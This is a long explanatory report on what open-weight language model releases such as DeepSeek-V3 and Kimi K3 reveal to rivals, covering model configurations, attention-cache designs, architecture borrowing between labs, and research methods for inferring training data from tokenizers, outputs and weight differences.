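# What open-weight releases teach rivals about building the next frontier model

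## What a weight release contains and what it leaves out

A large language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its design and on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Other developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China, let anyone download the weights of their models, which are called open-weight models. Rival developers can obviously run a model they download, but it is much less obvious whether the download also helps them train a stronger one. That depends first on what the download contains.

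### The files

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. A copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has 118 files and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Nearly all of that is weights, split into 96 files of mostly about 17 gigabytes each. (K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, that alone comes to 1.4 terabytes.)

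The remaining files are tiny. A 7-kilobyte configuration file contains the design, which Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, also summarises. The model has 93 layers and 896 parallel sub-networks called experts, 16 of which are used for each token (a word or fragment of a word). The release also includes a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 160,000, and Python code that prepares conversations and images for the model. The other files are a licence and a readme.

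Moonshot published more alongside Kimi K3 than most developers do. Diogenes's study notes, *Kimi K3*, list a 47-page technical report and six engineering repositories, including the code for the model's attention layers and the sandbox in which it practised multi-step tasks during training. Moonshot did not release the training data and, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, published only a description of how it collected the data.

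DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 with two sets of weights, one for the base model (the model after pretraining, before it is trained to follow instructions) and one for the finished chat model. The release also includes code for running the model, a script for converting the weights to another number format, a technical report, and separate licences for the code and the weights.

### How developers make a model, and what each step leaves behind

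Only two of the steps below, pretraining and post-training, normally produce weights that outsiders can download. The other steps are described in a paragraph or a table in a report, or not at all.

Developers start by gathering training text, much of it from the web. They remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much mathematics, code and ordinary prose to keep. The only detail outsiders reliably get is the total number of tokens, which was 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 and, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), 15.5 trillion for Moonshot's earlier model. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who assessed DeepSeek for the European Open Source AI Index, found descriptions of its filtering methods in earlier DeepSeek papers, but judged them too abstract for anyone to reproduce the dataset.

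The next item is ablations, experiments that change one choice and measure the effect. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), for example, Moonshot tested when to introduce images into training that was otherwise text. It held the total budget fixed and compared three schedules: 10% images from the start, 20% from the halfway point, or 50% for the last fifth of training. Images made up a tenth of all tokens in each case, so the comparison isolates timing. The early schedule scored 43.8 on visual reasoning and the late one 39.0. More surprisingly, the early schedule also did better on text knowledge, 45.5 against 43.1.

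The gaps are modest, but a developer makes many such choices, and settling each one takes computing time. Someone who downloads the K2.5 weights gets a model trained on one schedule, without the scores of the rejected schedules. Rivals know those scores only because Moonshot chose to publish the table, and developers vary a lot in how many such results they publish.

Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from the full dataset, takes most of the computing. DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), of which pretraining took 2.664 million, or about 96%. The developer can publish the base model that pretraining produces, but that file captures only the end of the run. Checkpoints from earlier in the run would let outsiders see how the model changed as it saw more data, but DeepSeek's download page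 has none. Outsiders also can't simply look up the optimizer (the rule that turns each error into an adjustment of the weights) or its settings in the weights. They know about MuonClip, the new optimizer used for Kimi K2, because Moonshot wrote about it, crediting it with getting the model through pretraining without a single sudden jump in error.

Many developers then continue with mid-training, a later stage of text prediction on selected material such as mathematics, code and worked solutions. They may also increase the amount of text the model can handle at once. Diogenes describes four stages of this for K3, from about 8,000 tokens to a million. An outsider who gets the resulting base model sees all the stages blended into one set of numbers.

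Post-training makes the base model useful for conversation and work. According to Diogenes, Moonshot first trained K3 on example answers. It then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialists for different subjects and levels of effort. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Finally, Moonshot trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists did, and the published weights are from that model. DeepSeek-V3's post-training was cheaper and relied on about 1.5 million example instructions, which DeepSeek did not publish either, as Blankvoort and Dingemanse point out.

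Developers evaluate models throughout this process because they need scores to choose between options. They publish long tables of results in the model card. A rival can learn from these tables how well the recipe worked, but very little about why.

### Open-weight and fully open

K3 and DeepSeek-V3 are typical of open-weight releases in this respect. Lambert (2026) gives the standard distinction in *Open Language Models*. An open-weight release lets people download and run the trained weights, while an open-source release adds the training data and code so that people can replicate or study the work. "Fully open" is the less contested term for a release with weights, data and code, and usually intermediate checkpoints. Lambert's examples are Pythia, SmolLM, Marin and OLMo, the last of which he helped build.

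"Open source" is contested in AI because the term already had a meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the accepted software definition, which has ten conditions on matters such as free redistribution and not discriminating between fields of use. Those conditions cover source code and licences but not training data, so the OSI wrote a separate definition for AI systems. It asks for enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not for the data itself. Even so, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the OSI asks for.

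The European index scores releases by degree instead of passing or failing them. Blankvoort and Dingemanse placed DeepSeek around the middle, a little more open than Meta's Llama and far behind OLMo. They called it "at best 'open weights'". Their main complaint after the missing data was that DeepSeek had published enough code to load and compress the model but nowhere near enough to repeat its training. They made that assessment in January 2025, but the index's August 2026 list looks much the same. Olmo 3, the Swiss model Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 are near the top, and the newer DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models are well below them.

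Nvidia's Nemotron models are a borderline case. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, cites them as truly open source, with weights, data and recipes all public. Lambert is more careful and says that Nvidia releases a good share of the data but not all of it. How much data Nvidia releases matters more to a rival than whether the models count as open source. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noticed that Moonshot consistently calls its own release "open weight" rather than "open source".

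Even a fully open release leaves out tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and have not written down, or cannot fully write down. An engineer who has watched many training runs may sense from an error curve that a run is about to go wrong, or that a promising small experiment won't hold up at a larger size, without being able to state a rule. Some of this knowledge can be written down. When Meta released its OPT model in 2022, it also published the logbook its engineers kept during training. Teams get the rest by hiring or working alongside people who have it, or by learning from their own failures.

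### From LLaMA to late 2026

Researchers shared weights long before chatbots, but Lambert starts his timeline of important open-weight models with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Llama 2 followed in July and the French company Mistral's first model in September, and in July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Chinese labs then took the lead. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later, Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 both came out in July. OpenAI, which had kept its main models closed since GPT-3, released the open-weight gpt-oss that August. In 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 between the two. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* names K3, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as that summer's standouts, and counts Nvidia's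 Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling as rare exceptions to Chinese dominance at the top. The newest contender is *K2-Horizon* (2026), from November, which is unrelated to Moonshot's K2. Its developers report first or second place among open-weight models on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks. The best closed models have stayed ahead throughout 2026, by a margin that depends on the test.

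### Use, derivatives and successors

People who argue about what rivals gain from these releases often have different gains in mind.

Using the model is the easiest benefit to get from a weight release. It takes hardware but no understanding of how the model was trained. On the day the K3 weights came out, Willison found seven providers already selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. DeepSeek's sample command for V3 spreads the model over two machines with eight processors each, and K3 is about four times larger than V3.

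A derivative is a model made by modifying or further training another developer's weights. The European index lists the original model for many derivatives. For example, Nvidia built Llama Nemotron on Meta's Llama 3.3, and the start-up Deep Cogito began from DeepSeek's V3 base model. Moonshot AI's K3 licence expressly allows derivatives. Its main restriction is that a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Purely internal use is exempt, so a competitor can analyse or retrain K3 internally without asking permission.

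Marcus compares an open-weight model to a cake sold without its recipe, which the buyer can ice but cannot remake with different flour. He slightly overstates the limits when he says that outsiders can only do post-training, since a firm can also continue pretraining on new data. But he is right that nobody outside the company can remove one source from the original data and train again, or run the company's training process on a different collection of text. A derivative starts from what its parent learned in pretraining, so a firm that makes only derivatives has to wait for the next release to get a better starting point.

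The gain that matters for the frontier is a successor, meaning a stronger model that a developer trains from scratch, and training one depends on the steps that the released files don't record. Moonshot AI says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing as K2 did. Its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), credits changes in the model's structure "together with refined training and data recipes". A rival can read the structure in the configuration file and the code, but the refined recipes are mostly missing. Moonshot does not say how much each contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement they could copy from the release.

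Showing that a release helped a rival build a successor requires evidence of three things. First, the rival trained its model from fresh weights, since otherwise the model is a derivative. Second, the model beat the released one in independent tests, because matching an old model a year later may only mean that the rival bought more processors. Third, some of the improvement came from the release. The best evidence for this would be an ablation in which the rival trained two otherwise identical models, with and without the borrowed element, using the same amount of computing. A statement in the rival's report that it adopted a design from DeepSeek is weaker evidence, because it establishes the borrowing but not how much the design helped or whether the firm learned of it from the weights, the paper or a new employee.

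Comparing firms avoids some of this difficulty. Every developer can download the same files on the same day. If the files provided most of what a developer needs to build a successor, firms with similar computing budgets should soon have models of similar strength. Large, lasting differences between those firms would suggest that building a successor also requires something the files don't contain.

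## What the files show about a model's design

A model's design is the easiest thing for a rival to learn from a download, because a computer needs it to set up the network before loading the weights. DeepSeek's code for running V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, reads the model's dimensions from a 503-byte text file.

### Reading a configuration

Like nearly all current language models, V3 is a transformer. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer first applies attention, which adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In most layers of a mixture-of-experts model such as V3, small feed-forward networks called experts replace the single large one, and a router picks which experts process each token. Engineers call a model without experts "dense".

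The documentation of EasyDeL, a software library independent of DeepSeek, lists V3's configuration fields. These matter most for the design:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| num_hidden_layers | 61 | layers in the stack |
| hidden_size | 7168 | width, the count of numbers that represent a token between layers |
| num_attention_heads | 128 | attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer |
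| kv_lora_rank | 512 | numbers stored per token and layer after compression |
| qk_rope_head_dim | 64 | further stored numbers that carry the token's position |
| n_routed_experts | 256 | experts the router can choose from in each layer |
| num_experts_per_tok | 8 | experts it chooses for each token |
| n_shared_experts | 1 | extra experts that every token uses |
| moe_intermediate_size | 2048 | inner width of an expert |
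| first_k_dense_replace | 3 | layers at the start that have no experts |
| n_group, topk_group | 8, 4 | groups of experts, and how many groups one token may draw on |

All this can be checked against the weights, since every matrix in the files has a name and a shape. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) matches the fields to the matrices they determine. Two engineers at Baichuan, a Chinese competitor of DeepSeek, published it in February 2025, two months after the release. For example, the matrix that does the compression is 512 by 7,168, and the router is 256 by 7,168, with one row for each expert.

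The shapes of the weights don't fully reveal a model's design. The files contain all 256 experts whether the model uses eight or eighty per token, so an outsider needs the configuration to learn that it uses eight.

### Counting the parameters

Each expert has three matrices. Two reduce the token's width from 7,168 to 2,048, and the third restores it, so an expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048, or about 44 million, parameters. All but the first three of the model's 61 layers have experts. With 256 routed experts in each of those 58 layers, the routed experts total about 654 billion parameters.

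The routed experts hold 97% of the model's parameters. Attention adds about 11 billion, by Zhang and Su's layer-by-layer count. The shared experts, the three dense layers, the routers and the vocabulary matrices make up the remaining 6 billion or so of the 671 billion total.

The same arithmetic gives the computing needed per token. Each token passes through nine experts per layer, eight chosen and one shared, and nine experts over 58 layers hold 23 billion parameters. With attention and the other parts, that makes about 37 billion, the figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). (Nine experts of width 2,048 are also exactly as wide as the feed-forward network in a dense V3 layer, 18,432. DeepSeek presumably sized them so that every layer does a similar amount of work.)

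This means V3 needs little computation to train for its size. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, estimates that training V3 takes about 250 billion calculations per token. It gives a figure of 2,448 billion, nearly ten times as many, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model in which every token uses every parameter. These figures don't measure what each model learns from a token, which also depends on the data.

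Zhang and Su wanted the counts for planning. Training takes far more memory than running a model because the processors also hold a gradient and several optimizer values for every weight. For one assumed layout over 1,024 processors, they calculated that each would need about 82 gigabytes before counting intermediate results, more than an 80-gigabyte chip can hold. Splitting this data across the processors instead of duplicating it reduces the figure to below 10 gigabytes. They point out that these layouts are not DeepSeek's. Still, within weeks of V3's release, a competitor could budget for training a model of its design without asking DeepSeek for information.

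### The memory a long text needs

The 512 and the 64 in the configuration belong to the part of V3's design that other firms have copied most visibly. In ordinary attention, each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the newest token's query with the earlier tokens' keys to determine how much of each earlier token's value to use. Those earlier keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a cache instead of recomputing them.

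A V3 with ordinary attention would need a large cache. With 128 heads, 128 numbers per head, and both a key and a value, each token would need 32,768 numbers in every layer. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that this takes 65,536 bytes, at two bytes per number. Over 61 layers, the total would be about 4 megabytes per token.

Llama 3.1 405B reduces the size of its key-value cache with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. *LIMINAL* (2025) lists 126 layers, 128 heads and 8 sets of keys and values for the model. Each key or value has 128 numbers, so the cache holds 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, this is about 516 kilobytes per token over the whole model.

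V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2. One matrix compresses the information for all 128 heads into 512 numbers, which other matrices expand when the heads use them. Another 64 numbers for position bring the total to 576 per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, the 61 layers take 70,272 bytes per token, roughly a seventh of Llama's figure. This requires some extra multiplication, as Raschka explains in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*.

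*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the KV cache of Llama 3.1 405B at 66.1 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 9 gigabytes for the same length. If an 80-gigabyte processor held nothing else, it could fit the cache for one such text with Llama or eight with V3.

Compressed attention also makes a model faster, because the processor has to read the whole cache to write each new token. Zhao and colleagues say that this reading limits writing speed more than the arithmetic does. They also call writing speed a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning, which needs huge numbers of written answers. A rival that adopts compressed attention can therefore generate more training answers on the same processors when it builds its next model.

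### Who copied what

In a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the interviewer assumed that most Chinese companies had copied Llama's architecture before DeepSeek-V2, but named no companies or changes they had made. Liang accepted the premise and called the choice reasonable for firms that wanted a product quickly. For his own purposes, he thought Llama's design was two generations behind the best in training efficiency and running cost.

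Llama's layout is still in use. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open models, includes a 3-billion-parameter model from February 2026 that stays close to Llama 3.2. The main change he notes is the use of separate matrices for embedding input tokens and predicting output tokens.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 is the best-known reuse of V3. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* describes V3 as K2's starting point, and K2's dimensions are consistent with that. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Moonshot raised the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384 and the total size to 1.04 trillion parameters. Each token still uses eight routed experts. The parameters used per token fell from 37 billion to 32.6 billion, so Moonshot must have made some other part of the network smaller. It seems to have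 left the attention cache unchanged. For Kimi K2.5, which keeps K2's text network, Raschka lists 61 layers and 68.6 KiB of cache per token, the same as V3's 70,272 bytes.

The French company Mistral changed more of the design it borrowed. In March 2026 it moved its Small line from a dense design to one with compressed attention and 128 experts per layer. Each token uses four of these experts plus a shared one. Raschka's cache figure for the model works out to 320 numbers per token per layer, compared with 576 for DeepSeek.

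Zhipu's GLM-5, from February 2026, uses both compressed attention and a later DeepSeek invention, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced with V3.2. Sparse attention adds a small component called an indexer, which ranks the earlier tokens so that the heads attend only to the highest-ranked ones (2,048 in several models that use it). GLM-5 caches 704 numbers per token per layer, which is consistent with DeepSeek's 576 for compressed attention plus 128 for the indexer.

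Zhipu's designers combined these with their own choices of 78 layers and 744 billion parameters. In June they released a version that runs the indexer once and reuses its ranking in the next three layers, which reduces the computation needed for very long texts. Later in the year Tencent and Mistral also combined DeepSeek's sparse attention with reuse of rankings across layers. In April 2026 Tencent's 295-billion-parameter preview still used grouped-query attention and needed 320 KiB of memory per token. By August Tencent had a 770-billion-parameter model with compressed and sparse attention that needed 93 KiB.

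Labs also borrow designs from developers other than DeepSeek. In August, a smaller GLM model used Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's method, in place of most of its DeepSeek-style layers. This method keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. In November, Moonshot used DeepSeek's sparse attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Firms often kept DeepSeek's exact numbers. The cache sizes of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both fit 576 per layer. So does K3's, although only 24 of its 93 layers use this kind of attention. A model from October 2026 that extends Ling 3.0 Flash has the same compression sizes as V3, 1,536 for queries and 512 for keys and values. At least some of these teams probably took a setting that worked and spent their computing on something else, although each may have run its own tests and arrived at the same values. Either way, a competitor can start from a value that works.

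Many developers have not adopted compressed attention, even though it saves a lot of memory. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka found that 96 of 138 catalogued models used grouped-query attention or a close relative. Firms can evidently build very large models without compressed attention, since Meta released one with 816 billion parameters in October 2026.

It is less clear how much of this borrowing depended on the weights. DeepSeek had described compressed attention in its V2 paper in May 2024, and the V3 report gives most of the values in the table above. ByteByteGo says that Moonshot started from the report. The files add exact settings, working code and, probably most usefully, proof that the design works in a finished model. An AI researcher quoted in the introduction to Liang's interview said that most companies would lack confidence in a proposal to change attention and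 would reject it at the planning stage. DeepSeek needed a dedicated team and months of work to make compressed attention usable. A firm that copies the design avoids that work and the risk that it fails.

### What the design leaves unexplained

A setting reveals little about its purpose, as the last row of the configuration table shows. V3's 256 experts are divided into eight groups, and each token may use experts from at most four groups. DeepSeek set this limit to reduce network traffic, but an outsider might think it reflects a discovery about how models learn.

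Zhao and colleagues explain why DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines, or nodes. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with the links between chips slowed to comply with export rules. Each node holds eight of these chips, and data still move about four times as fast within a node as between nodes. DeepSeek put each group of 32 experts on its own node. Without the limit, a token's eight experts could be on eight different nodes, and the token would have to cross the slow network eight times. With the limit, it crosses at most four times, and the faster links inside each node carry it to the individual experts. A rival with a different network might do better with another limit or none, but it couldn't learn that from the configuration file.

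The files don't show which designs a lab rejected, just as they didn't show Moonshot's rejected image schedules. Zhao and colleagues describe LogFMT, a number format that DeepSeek's engineers invented to shrink the data that experts send each other. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, it gave better accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats at the same size. The engineers dropped it because converting numbers to and from the format could add 50% to 100% overhead to communication on their chips.

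The files don't record the reasons for design choices either. The V3 files show that DeepSeek chose compressed over grouped-query attention, but the evidence for that choice is in the V2 paper. Raschka reports that grouped-query attention did worse there than ordinary attention, while compressed attention did slightly better. Alibaba used a shared expert in an earlier model but dropped it from Qwen3. The configuration shows the change, but ByteByteGo found no reason for it in the Qwen3 report. Developers still disagree about whether to use shared experts. DeepSeek kept its shared expert in V4, Meta's October model has none, and a November model from the Marin project has two per layer.

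The files describe a design at only one size, so they don't show whether it would still work in a larger model, which a successor will often be. DeepSeek's own evidence on this is limited. Zhao and colleagues say that full comparisons at V3's size would have cost too much, so the team tested each technique on small models, made minor adjustments on large ones and then combined everything in a single full run. They tested 8-bit training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters and found a loss of accuracy below 0.25%. DeepSeek therefore has the smaller experiments and a team that has learned how far to trust them, but no set of full-size experiments to keep from its rivals. When Moonshot took the design to a trillion parameters, training was unstable until the company developed MuonClip, according to ByteByteGo.

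DeepSeek has since revised much of the design. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps V3's 61 layers and width of 7,168, but it has 384 experts per layer instead of 256, each 50% wider. Each token uses six experts instead of eight, and the first three layers now have experts too. New forms of attention merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, up to 128 at a time in some layers, so Raschka estimates the growing cache at under 10 KiB per token. A firm that copied V3 in 2025 got a sound design, but one that DeepSeek was about to replace, and the V3 files did not show which parts DeepSeek already considered weak.

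### How much a better design is worth

In the July 2024 interview, Liang roughly estimated that China's best models might be behind the international best by a factor of two in model structure and training dynamics (roughly, how efficiently a run makes progress). A Chinese developer would then need twice the computing for the same result. He estimated another factor of two in data efficiency, which would require twice the data and again twice the computing. Together, the two gaps would require four times the computing.

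He didn't explain how he reached either figure, and his estimate describes the gap in mid-2024, not the gap now. His division of the gap into two factors is still useful. By his numbers, a firm that fully caught up on structure and training dynamics would still need twice as much computing as the leaders because of its data. Copying a configuration wouldn't fully close even the first part of the gap, because training dynamics depend on settings that the configuration doesn't contain. DeepSeek also had few leading designs to copy in 2024, because the best international labs mostly kept theirs closed, so it had to close the gap with its own inventions.

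Comparing released models does little to isolate the effect of each design choice. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 are both mixture-of-experts models, but Maverick sends each token through two wide experts, while V3 uses nine narrow ones. Unlike V3, Maverick also has experts only in every other layer and uses grouped-query attention. The models' data and training differ as well. Raschka concludes that with so many small differences, it is hard to say how any one of them affects performance.

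Successive releases that share a design are more informative. In the first half of 2026, Moonshot released K2.5, K2.6 and a coding model on the same text network and put its effort into training. Zhipu's April update of GLM-5 likewise kept the network and changed mainly the post-training. Both firms evidently expected to gain more from further training than from a new design, at least for a few months. However, these models built on existing weights, so they are little evidence of how a design affects training from scratch.

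A German-English model from July 2026 comes closer to the case of a successor. Its developers trained the unmodified design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano from scratch on 26.7 trillion tokens and documented the full data mixture. Since the two models share the same design, any difference in ability must come from the data and the training.

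## What can be inferred about training data and methods

Training data leave traces in a model's tokenizer and weights, though the configuration file contains nothing about them. Researchers have tried several ways to infer the training data and methods from these traces. Most require prior knowledge, such as samples of similar text or the name of the optimizer, which limits what a rival can learn from a release.

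### Proportions from the tokenizer

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single bytes and counts every neighbouring pair in a large sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, counts again, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its set size. Anyone who downloads the tokenizer gets the full, ordered list of merges, because the software applies them in that order to split new text.

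Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* that the order of a tokenizer's merges limits what its training sample can have contained. Suppose the sample came from two sources, A and B. The pair "th" occurs 30 times per thousand pairs in A and 10 in B, while "he" occurs 25 times in A and 20 in B. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "he", "th" must have been at least as common as "he" in the whole sample. If a is A's share of the sample, then 30a + 10(1 − a) ≥ 25a + 20(1 − a), so A makes up at least two thirds of the sample.

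Later merges narrow the range. Merging "th" into a single token removes the many cases of "he" that were part of "the", so the pairs have to be recounted after every merge. Suppose "in" is merged next, ahead of "er". If "in" now occurs 18 times per thousand in A and 26 in B, while "er" occurs 22 times in A and 14 in B, then A can be at most three quarters of the text. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, each of the most frequent pair at the time, so together they limit the possible proportions to a very narrow range.

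Hayase and colleagues solve for all the shares at once with linear programming, a standard technique for problems with many such inequalities. Some of the inequalities conflict because the researchers count pairs in their own samples of each language or source, not in the developer's data. They therefore choose the shares that violate the inequalities least in total.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures, 100 for each type of mixture. With five natural languages, the typical error works out to about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 20 for random guesses. English books, web pages and academic papers are harder to separate because they share most of their vocabulary, and the error for these was a little over one point. Accuracy also depends on the samples used. For mixtures of ten languages, using Wikipedia samples for tokenizers trained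 on web text raised the error from about 0.015 points to 1.7, which is still good enough for most purposes.

They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. They estimated that code made up 63% of the data used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer and that languages other than English made up 39% of the data used for GPT-4o's, figures OpenAI had not published.

The main weakness of tokenizer analysis is that a developer can train the tokenizer and the model on different data. Meta reported that 82% of the first LLaMA's training data came from two web collections and 4.5% from books. The tokenizer analysis gives 11% web text and 23% books. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate, book-heavy sample. A rival who copied the inferred shares would have used a much larger share of books and a much smaller share of web text than Meta did.

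Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer has the 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's plus 27,744 new ones. Nearly half the text used to learn the new merges was not in English, although Meta put the non-English share of Llama 3's training data at only a little over 5%. OLMo took its tokenizer from GPT-NeoX, so its merges reflect the dataset behind that older model. The model card for *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, describes its tokenizer as an extension of GPT-4o's. In these cases the method may identify the tokenizer's training data perfectly and still provide no information about the newer model's data.

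### Proportions from what a model writes

Free generation avoids this problem because it uses the model itself. Pretraining trains a model to match the frequencies in its data, so a model trained on a lot of code should often produce code when nothing steers it. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) prompted base models with only the marker that begins a text and sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each. Another language model then sorted the texts into domains such as web, code, books and academic writing.

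They checked the results against models whose developers had documented their data. The share of web-like text that a model wrote correlated with the share of web text in its training data at r = 0.916, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Finer features of style, such as sentence length, matched less well. (A high correlation doesn't mean that the two shares are equal. If every model wrote half as much web text as it had read, the correlation would still be perfect. A rival who wanted actual percentages would have to calibrate the method on documented models first.)

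The study covered 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with up to 110 billion parameters, and excluded mixture-of-experts models. It therefore doesn't show how well the method works on large mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3. The method would be even harder to apply to Kimi K3, because its published weights have been post-trained, which changes what a model writes unprompted.

Liu and colleagues combined these estimates with each model's documented design and data, and tested which features went with better scores. Adding these features improved predictions of test results by 3% to 28% over predictions from size and token count alone. The best compromise between language and coding tasks was at about 15% to 25% code in the training data. Such findings are probably more valuable to a rival than any single model's proportions, and they can't be obtained from a single release. However,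 models with more code also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can suggest which ablations to run first but can't replace them.

A related method estimates how often particular names appeared in the training data. For some kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, a single linear formula can approximate much of the model's computation. The formula takes the model's internal representation of "Miles Davis" and gives roughly the representation that leads to "trumpet". *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that such formulas work best for kinds of fact whose paired terms often appear together in the training data (r = 0.82). In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, a nearly perfect formula consistently existed once the pairs for a kind of fact had appeared together about 1,000 times on average.

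They then trained a regression to do the reverse, estimating a term's frequency from how well the formula worked. The regression gave only approximate ranges, but it also worked on a second model trained on different data. They could fit it only because the training data for OLMo and GPT-J are public. Fully open releases therefore help outsiders analyse models whose developers publish only the weights.

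### Substitute data from weight differences

DeepSeek published V3's weights from before and after post-training. Subtracting the first set from the second gives the total change post-training made. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses such a difference to find public text that would change the base model in a similar way.

Their method, SELECT, starts with a large collection of public texts, which the finished model labels. For each text it computes a gradient, the direction in which one step of training on that text would move the base model's weights. It then looks for a set of texts that makes this sum as large as possible:

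Σ g(x) · (θ_final − θ_base)

Here g(x) is the gradient for text x, taken in the direction that improves the model's prediction, and the θs are the two sets of weights. The product measures how far each gradient points along the change that fine-tuning made. Suppose a model has only two weights and fine-tuning changed them by (3, 1). A text with gradient (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, while one with gradient (−1, 2) scores −1, so SELECT ranks the first text higher.

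SELECT adds one text at a time, taking account of the combined gradient of the texts already in the set, because many of the highest-scoring texts are near-duplicates. Just taking the highest-scoring texts did worse than choosing at random on a news classification task. To reduce computation, SELECT computes gradients only for the model's last layer and compresses them. It also compares them with points on a straight line between the two sets of weights, which stand in for the checkpoints that developers don't publish.

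Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, on three classification tasks. They then tried to replace the training data with 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on each set of texts:

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
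| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT closed about 64% of the gap between random passages and the true data on AG News, 41% on DBPedia and 33% on IMDB. The finished model also labelled the random passages, so the improvement comes from SELECT's choice of texts.

SELECT finds a substitute for the training data rather than the data itself. In the AG News test, the passages it chose were hardly closer in meaning to the real training texts than random passages were (a distance of 1.07, against 1.11 for random ones). This may not matter to a rival who only wants to reproduce a behaviour, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what the developer did.

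The results for a more realistic kind of fine-tuning were mixed. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, SELECT reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 3.31 with random texts to 2.30, close to the 2.01 of the true data. With the 1-billion-parameter version, it reached 2.61, but taking the texts that were easiest to predict gave 2.63, so the gradients added almost nothing.

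The test conditions were also favourable. Morris and colleagues assume that the outsider knows the optimizer and the number of training steps. Their fine-tuning sets had 10,000 texts of at most 64 tokens each, while DeepSeek used about 1.5 million instruction examples for a model roughly 200 times larger than the largest one they tested. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model writes its own training answers during the run, so there is no fixed set to look for. The method also can't recover pretraining data unless the developer publishes the random weights the run started from.

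### Memorised text and rare tokens

Models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word. Morris and colleagues cite work from 2021 and 2023 in which researchers extracted individual training examples from text that models generated. An outsider can sample a model many times, or give it the beginning of a known document and check whether the model continues it correctly.

Outsiders can extract only a small part of the pretraining data from a model's weights. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes each, that is about 60 terabytes of text, nearly 90 times the size of its weights at one byte per parameter. Post-training data is more exposed because there is far less of it. Morris and colleagues note that a fine-tuning set is often smaller than a gigabyte, while a trillion-parameter model can take up two terabytes. An outsider can look for this data by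 prompting a chat model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that the model generates both the request and the answer.

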